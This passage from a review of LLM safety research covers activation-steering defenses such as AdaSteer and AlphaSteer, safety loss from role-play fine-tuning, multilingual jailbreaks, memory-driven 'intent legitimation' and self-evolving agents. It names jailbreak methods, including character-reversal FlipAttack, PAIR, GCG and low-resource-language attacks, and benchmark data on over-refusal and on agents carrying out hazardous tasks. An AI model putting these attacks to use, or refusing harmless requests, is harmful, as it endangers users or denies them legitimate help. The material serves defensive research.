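The ablations fit this reading. If the compliance vector lay along a separate line, replacing it with a reversed rejection vector should make the results considerably worse. The replacement slightly improved defense on LLaMA-3.1 and improved both defense and compliance on Gemma-2. However, it lowered defense on Qwen2.5 and AlpacaEval scores on all three models, possibly because c varies from layer to layer while the reversed vector uses the same ratio in every layer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that simple reversal is "suboptimal", which holds for AlpacaEval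 but not for defense or compliance on Gemma-2.

The Qwen2.5 results without the rejection vector are consistent with this. With only the compliance vector active, a negative coefficient should produce refusals and a positive one should remove them. Defense against ReNeLLM, with an average coefficient of −0.48, rose from 3% to 51%, while defense against AIM, with a coefficient of 0.31, fell from 92% to 25%.

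### AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer, a preprint from June 2025 that was revised in February 2026, came out of the group in Singapore that Zhao had visited. Leheng Sheng and Changshuo Shen led it, and Zhao is third of nine authors. It replaces AdaSteer's positions and fitted lines with a matrix Δ, which computes the steering vector directly from the activation:

h' = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero when the prompt is harmless and equal to the refusal vector r when it is harmful. They build Δ in two steps.

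The first is a null-space projection. Suppose the columns of a matrix H_b are the activations of many harmless prompts. Its null space consists of the directions in which none of those activations has any component. To find it, the method computes H_b H_bᵀ, takes the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, and puts them side by side in a matrix U. The projection is

P = UUᵀ

Multiplying any harmless activation in H_b by P gives zero, so any matrix of the form Δ = MP leaves those activations alone.

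The second step chooses M by regularized least squares. If H_m holds the activations of harmful prompts and R repeats the refusal vector r once for each of them, M minimizes

‖M P H_m − R‖² + α‖M P‖²

The first term is small when harmful activations map to r. The second keeps the matrix from fitting the examples too closely.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose every harmless activation lies on the horizontal axis, at points such as (3, 0) and (5, 0). The projection P then erases the horizontal coordinate and keeps the vertical one. Let a harmful prompt have the activation (4, 2) and let r be (−1, 3). P turns (4, 2) into (0, 2), and with α set to zero, least squares gives

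Δ = [0 −0.5; 0 1.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix sends (4, 2) to (−1, 3), which is r, and sends (5, 0) to (0, 0). A borderline prompt at (5, 0.2) gets a tenth of r. The example also shows how the method could fail: a jailbreak whose activation lay exactly on the horizontal axis would get no steering at all.

With real activations, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. As a result, harmless prompts still get a little steering. They test seven jailbreaks, replacing the low-resource-language attack used for AdaSteer with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. GSM8K is a test of grade-school math.

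| Model | Version | Defense success | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original | 48.00 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81 |
| | Fixed refusal vector | 100.00 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.93 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 20.57 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 96 |
| | Fixed refusal vector | 100.00 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.29 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 95 |
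| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 24.69 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 79 |
| | Fixed refusal vector | 99.37 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.20 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 79 |

AlphaSteer keeps nearly all the protection of the fixed vector with a small fraction of the loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Its scores can't be compared with AdaSteer's because the two papers built their attacks differently. For example, Qwen2.5 without steering resists the AIM attack 92% of the time in one paper and 25% in the other. The AlphaSteer paper cites AdaSteer but leaves it out of its main comparison.

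AlphaSteer needs about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones, far more data than AdaSteer. With only 3,000 harmless prompts, XSTest compliance on LLaMA-3.1 fell from 91.2% to 58%, since a smaller sample covers less of the space that harmless prompts occupy. The prompts don't have to cover every subject, though. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the math examples, GSM8K scores stayed the same on LLaMA-3.1 and fell by four points on Qwen2.5.

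AlphaSteer still has one global strength, λ, and its results can depend heavily on it. One version of FlipAttack, for example, scrambles a request by reversing its characters. On LLaMA-3.1, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of these prompts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at the default of 0.5.

### Tests by other researchers

The most informative outside test comes from Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*. (The paper calls steering "activation patching", but nothing in it changes a model's weights.) Canesse and colleagues began with 50 harmful requests per model that the model had actually answered. For each they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts copied the request's structure and five reused its alarming words. A good defense should refuse the first set and answer the second. The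 results are percentages:

| Model | Harmful refused: original | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | Harmless answered: original | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 87.9 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 84.4 | 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.2 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 | 87.6 | 65.8 | 98.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

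Both methods clearly make models refuse more harmful requests, and both handle harmless requests better than a fixed refusal vector does. But the side effects are much larger than the original papers reported. Zhao and colleagues found that AdaSteer reduced over-refusal on LLaMA-3.1, while in this test it made the model refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. Some of the difference comes from the prompts, which were written to resemble requests that the defense should block. On LLaMA-3.1, AlphaSteer's mistakes came mostly from prompts that shared a harmful request's structure, while AdaSteer also made the model refuse many that shared its words.

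Canesse and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. AdaSteer lowered scores by 2.5 to 11.9 points and AlphaSteer by 2.5 to 10.3, with the largest losses on Mistral. The AdaSteer paper had measured general ability only with AlpacaEval, which may not reveal a loss of knowledge.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer between reducing toxic output and preserving the model's abilities. The method trains a small classifier at each layer to estimate how closely each token's activation resembles those from unwanted text, then scales the steering by that estimate. It can be added to existing steering methods. With limits on how much fluency and MMLU scores could fall, its best version cut toxic output on Gemma-2-2B from 18.53% to 0.91%, compared with 6.89% for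 AlphaSteer. On Qwen2.5-7B, toxic output fell from 29.39% to 9.79%, compared with 16.32% for AlphaSteer.

That comparison provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because it measures toxic language. Each method also learned from only 32 sentences of each kind, and AlphaSteer is known to perform worse when harmless examples are scarce. Even a plain steering vector applied at constant strength beat AlphaSteer on two of the three models.

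*TERM*, from November 2026, compares how widely the model's attention spreads while it reads the prompt and while it writes, and uses the change to weaken or reverse one layer's contribution. It uses no preset refusal direction. Dang and colleagues report average defense success of 97.00% on LLaMA-3.1, 98.43% on Qwen2.5 and 89.29% on Gemma-2, with less over-refusal than AdaSteer on all three. Their AdaSteer defense scores match the 2025 paper's for every attack, so they were apparently copied rather than replicated.

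### Adaptive attackers and stated limits

Defenses, including steering, generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking AdaSteer, but in *CounterSteer* (2026), a steering defense against malicious instructions hidden in outside content cut an adaptive attacker's success rate to about a quarter of its usual level. Sheng and colleagues ran one such test themselves, giving GCG full access to the steered LLaMA-3.1 for 200 search steps. AlphaSteer resisted 95.5% of the resulting prompts, compared with 79.5% for a fixed refusal vector and 57.5% for the original model. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack with a short search.

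Zhao and colleagues list two main limits of AdaSteer: they tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and they assume that adding vectors along straight lines is enough to control behavior. They also write that "no security measure is absolute". Sheng and colleagues say that AlphaSteer's effect is unknown on larger models and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also warn that someone could make a model easier to jailbreak by putting the reverse of the refusal vector into the least-squares step.

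## How role-play, other languages, memory and experience weaken safety

SafePatching and the steering methods add protection to a finished model. Zhao's group has also studied how safety weakens when nobody is attacking the model, for example when a developer trains it to play a character, a user writes in Swahili, or a chatbot starts storing facts about its users. The group's 2026 work extends this research to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks step by step, such as operating a web browser.

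### Fine-tuning for role-play

Developers of chatbot characters often fine-tune a general model on text in the character's voice. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues measured the effect on safety by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B separately for each of 95 characters in RoleBench, a public dataset. The average role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

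The loss varied widely by character. In a closer study of ten characters, the model for Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. The model for Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%.

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals. The main experiments include no comparison with ordinary text of the same length, so they don't show how much of the average loss comes from role-play itself. The differences between characters are better evidence that the role matters. However, GPT-4o graded the answers with instructions to check only whether each one "explicitly rejects" the question. If the Freddy Krueger model replied to a dangerous question with a threat and no useful information, that would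 count as a failure to refuse, so the villains' scores may exaggerate the harm.

The remedy, SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning), first looks for training examples that are likely to weaken safety. It runs the original model with two different system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. One describes the character. The other adds that the character is disrespectful and dishonest and must answer every question regardless of morality or law. For each training question x and answer y, the method computes two scores:

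s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_role and π_unsafe are the answer's probabilities under each prompt, and π_ref is its probability with no system prompt. The example goes into a "harmful" set, D_h, if s_role is lower than s_unsafe. Both scores have the same denominator, so this only tests whether the unsafe instructions make the answer more likely than the character description alone does. An answer could therefore end up in the set just for being rude.

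SaRFT then trains on all the examples with the loss

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

L_KL = Σ_(x,y)∈D_h p_θ(y|x) log [p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and p_θ is the probability under the model being trained. L_KL penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior on the examples in D_h, and λ sets the size of the penalty. SaRFT keeps these suspect examples but limits how much they can change the model. D_h held about 41% of Gaston's examples, 40% of Freddy Krueger's, 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Hawking's.

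These are averages over the ten characters, with full fine-tuning. The last two columns are percentages, and higher is better throughout.

| Model | Version | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Original | 21.50 | 95.06 | 78.80 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.62 | 72.97 | 46.10 |
| | SaRFT, with D_h chosen at random | 25.64 | 82.86 | 46.42 |
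| | SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08 | 62.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 18.84 | 94.31 | 45.60 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.44 | 81.31 | 47.34 |
| | SaRFT | 26.33 | 91.98 | 54.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 19.91 | 98.10 | 30.40 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.58 | 91.44 | 35.94 |
| | SaRFT | 28.69 | 95.15 | 39.46 |

SaRFT recovers much of the lost safety with almost no loss in role-play performance. On plain harmful requests, most of the benefit comes from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. In LLaMA-3, a random set of examples of the same size restored about 10 of the 14 points that SaRFT restored. The choice of examples matters far more against jailbreaks, where the random set barely helped.

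Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 became more resistant to jailbreaks even with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models worse at decoding attacks written in ciphers or computer code. If so, the added resistance came from reduced capability rather than greater caution. The study tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and its benchmarks don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

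In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) found similar losses in reasoning models. The reasoning model s1.1-32B scored 37.34% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 77.26% for the Qwen2.5-32B chat model it came from. It refused 49.38% of plainly harmful requests, while the chat model refused 95.00%.

### Other languages

Most safety training is in English, and models often answer harmful requests in other languages that they would refuse in English. Training on translated examples is the obvious fix, but machine translation into languages with little online text produces many errors. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, instead use the model's behavior in its strongest language as a target for the others. They measure that behavior with the reward gap:

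RG = (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x)

Here x is a harmful question, y_w is a safe answer, y_l is an unsafe one, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. A larger gap means the model favors the safe answer more strongly. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer, and a longer text has a lower total probability.

On 100 questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and an attack success rate of 9%. In Korean the gap was 0.29 and the attack success rate 50%, and in Swahili they were 0.05 and 57%. MPO (Multilingual reward gaP Optimization) narrows these differences by minimizing, on average over the training pairs,

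L = (β RG_t − RG_d)² + ‖h_d − h_ref‖²

RG_t is the gap in the target language, and it changes during training. RG_d is the gap for the same question and answers in the dominant language, usually English, computed with a frozen copy of the original model. With β set to 1, a Swahili gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 make the first term 2.34. Raising the Swahili gap to 1.00 reduces the term to 0.34. The second term keeps the model's activations for dominant-language text, h_d, close to their original values, h_ref.

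The training data came from only 100 English questions and their translations. MultiJail, the main test, has 315 harmful questions that native speakers translated. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is safer. ORPO, which also trains on preferred and rejected answers, was the strongest competing method on LLaMA-3.1.

| Model | Version | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average, six languages |
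|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original | 14.60 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 |
| | ORPO | 9.52 | 18.73 | 21.27 | 11.48 |
| | MPO | 2.22 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 2.54 | 20.32 | 14.60 | 10.95 |
| | MPO | 0.63 | 16.51 | 7.94 | 6.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 12.70 | 73.02 | 98.10 | 37.62 |
| | MPO | 7.30 | 53.65 | 92.38 | 30.32 |

(The paper prints 5.98 as MPO's average on LLaMA-3.1, but the six scores average 5.50.)

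Qwen2.5's 98% attack success rate in Swahili reflects its poor Swahili more than a tendency to help with harm, because the grading counts irrelevant answers as successful attacks. The model often wrote answers unrelated to the question, and it scored only 2.37 out of 10 on the Swahili version of MT-Bench. MPO can't transfer safety to a language that the model can barely use.

Zhao and colleagues' safety results don't support their argument that MPO's target, each example's own English gap, is better than one fixed number. When they used 1.58 as the target for every example, average attack success on LLaMA-3.1 was 5.13%, slightly lower than with MPO, and the MT-Bench average was 5.17, compared with 5.25 for MPO. The size of the target matters much more. A target of 0.1 raised attack success to 56.91%, because the squared loss also shrinks any gap that is already above the target.

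MPO left general ability in the target languages roughly unchanged on tests of conversation, knowledge and math. None of those tests measures over-refusal, a likely side effect of training a model to prefer refusals in six more languages.

### Memories that make harmful requests look innocent

Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve the relevant ones when the user returns. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that accurate, harmless memories can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request. They call this "intent legitimation". In one example, an agent with a stored memory that the user enjoyed hiking treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

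Guo and colleagues' benchmark, PS-Bench, uses the conversation histories of ten fictional users and 750 harmful requests. They tested five models with five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request, and compared them with the same models without memory. The attack success rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest increase was from 23.13% to 26.79%, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0. The largest was from 9.00% to 30.93%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, had the smallest increase on four of the five models.

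A second experiment suggests that the content of the prompt matters, though its greater length might explain some of this. Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to some users' histories. Attack success rose mainly for requests related to the theme. In a third experiment, they wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit the users' lives. Without memory, Qwen3-235B complied with 11.35% of these, about the same as for the general requests. With memory, it complied with 22.60% to 29.26%, depending on the system.

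Guo and colleagues also found that retrieved memories in Qwen3-8B moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. AdaSteer uses activations to decide how strongly to steer a model.

The proposed remedy takes two steps and requires no training. First, a language model reads the request and the numbered memories and lists any memories that could make the request seem normal or justified. Then it writes a reminder of two to four sentences, warning the answering model not to let personal details excuse a harmful request. The memories stay in the prompt. On GPT-4o-mini, the remedy lowered the attack success rate from 28.73% to 19.63% with MemOS, from 28.46% to 19.40% with MemU, and from 29.66% to 24.14% with A-mem.

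Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause of the drop in safety. But two of the three results are below the 23.13% that GPT-4o-mini scored with no memory, so the reminder probably makes the model more cautious in general. Giving the same reminder to a model without memory would help separate the two effects.

The reminder's side effects also need more testing. With A-mem, the score for answering questions about past conversations fell from 29.95 to 24.38 in the main table and to 21.16 in the appendix. The lower figure is probably right, since 24.38 is also the original score on another measure in the next column. With MemOS, the score rose slightly. More worryingly, the instructions for writing the reminder list expressions of hopelessness and psychological distress among the contexts that warrant refusal. An agent that followed them closely could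 turn away the people Zhao's emotional-support systems are meant to help. PS-Bench has no harmless requests that would reveal this. It also tests only single requests to chatbots without tools.

### Agents that learn from experience

The memories in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* are about the user. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store lessons from their own work. Three of its coauthors, Xuda Zhi, Yongbo Huang and Hao He, are from SERES, a Chinese carmaker, and also coauthored the PS-Bench paper, though neither study involves cars.

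After each task, the agent has a record of its actions and feedback on the result. It condenses these into a short note and adds the note to a memory M. When a new task x arrives, the agent retrieves the most relevant notes, M(x), and places them in the prompt:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

The model's output changes as the agent's notes change, but its weights stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues tested an offline version, in which the agent collects all its notes before the safety test, and an online version, in which it keeps adding notes as it works. In both versions, the agent retrieves three notes per step.

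The offline web agents learned from 812 harmless tasks on copies of ordinary websites. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, and on the web section of Agent-SafetyBench. A separate group of agents learned from 269 harmless tasks in a simulated home and was tested on 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench. The table shows attack success rates before and after learning, in percent, for five of the seven models.

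| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these changes are small, such as Claude's rise of six tasks on BrowserART. But attack success rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if experience had no effect.

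To test whether longer prompts were responsible, Zhao and colleagues ran a control experiment with the online version. They removed the notes and padded the instructions to the same average length with wordy restatements. On BrowserART, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37% of the time at the start, 51% with the notes and 38% with the padding. For Claude, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. This rules out prompt length as the main cause. It doesn't show which part of the notes weakens safety, because the padding also differs from the notes in subject and tone.

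Annotators examined cases in which notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved notes that encouraged action. For example, an agent asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet retrieved advice about activating key components and breaking tasks into steps, and then planned to carry out the task. The individual notes were harmless, but none of them covered when to stop.

In other cases, the notes fixed a formatting problem that had kept the agent from completing the task. These made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART, but 26.5% on SafeAgentBench, where Claude's share was 38.9%. In these cases, the agent had been less competent before learning, not safer. Low competence may also explain why Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, had the lowest attack success in the simulated home.

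Because agents in real use will also meet harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues added notes from 50 harmful tasks to the notes from harmless ones. They used records of refusals, records of completed tasks, or both. Notes from completed harmful tasks raised attack success further. Notes from refusals kept it low, even when mixed with notes from completed tasks, but they also reduced success on harmless tasks. In the simulated home, the mixture fell between the other two on both measures. The paper presents these results as curves without exact values. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower success on harmless tasks as over-refusal, the side effect that SafePatching uses its second patch to counter. A count of refusals would make this more certain, because an agent can also attempt a harmless task and fail.

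### Other work on agent memory

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, independently found that memory can make agents less safe without any change to their weights. Their agents answer questions in areas such as health and finance, or carry out tasks with tools, over three rounds, storing each response in memory before the next round. Agents without memory were safer, and on the tool tasks the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 81.9% in the first round to 91.6% in the third.

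The starting rates are so high because Xie and colleagues put misleading entries in the memory from the beginning. Their benchmark therefore supports the claim that stored experience can override a model's caution, but not Zhao and colleagues' more surprising claim that harmless experience is enough to do so.

It also raises doubts about remedies that rely on prompts. Safety guidelines in the prompt lowered the success rate of first-round attacks on Qwen3-235B from 76.9% to 49.1% on questions, but only from 77.1% to 74.7% on tool tasks. Adding a tool for correcting memories lowered the rates to 20.4% and 69.5%. The reminder that worked for Guo and colleagues' chatbots might be much less effective for an agent that uses tools.

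### From benchmarks to deployed agents

GPT-4o graded the safety tests in the role-play, MPO and self-evolving agent studies. If it is consistently too strict or too lenient, the scores before and after a change are both affected, so the direction of most results is fairly reliable. Their size is less certain, especially when the change also affects style, as role-play does. The studies also use different criteria, since MPO counts an irrelevant answer as a successful attack, whereas PS-Bench counts an answer as harmful only if it provides details that could help someone do harm.

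Human checks give some reassurance about the automatic grading. Guo and colleagues used a separate automatic grader for PS-Bench, and it agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 responses. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's grades in the agent study correlate strongly with human grades. Neither check shows that the tasks represent real danger. For example, SafeAgentBench's hazardous tasks include throwing an egg, which counts as much toward the score as starting a fire.

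The agent results are good evidence that a memory of past successes can make a model more willing to act, but weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would cause harm. That also depends on what users ask for and on safeguards outside the model, such as limits on its permissions or human approval for risky steps. In the longest run, attack success for Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps. The risk could also be higher than the benchmarks suggest, because an agent in daily use could store far more experience, some of it false or planted by an attacker.
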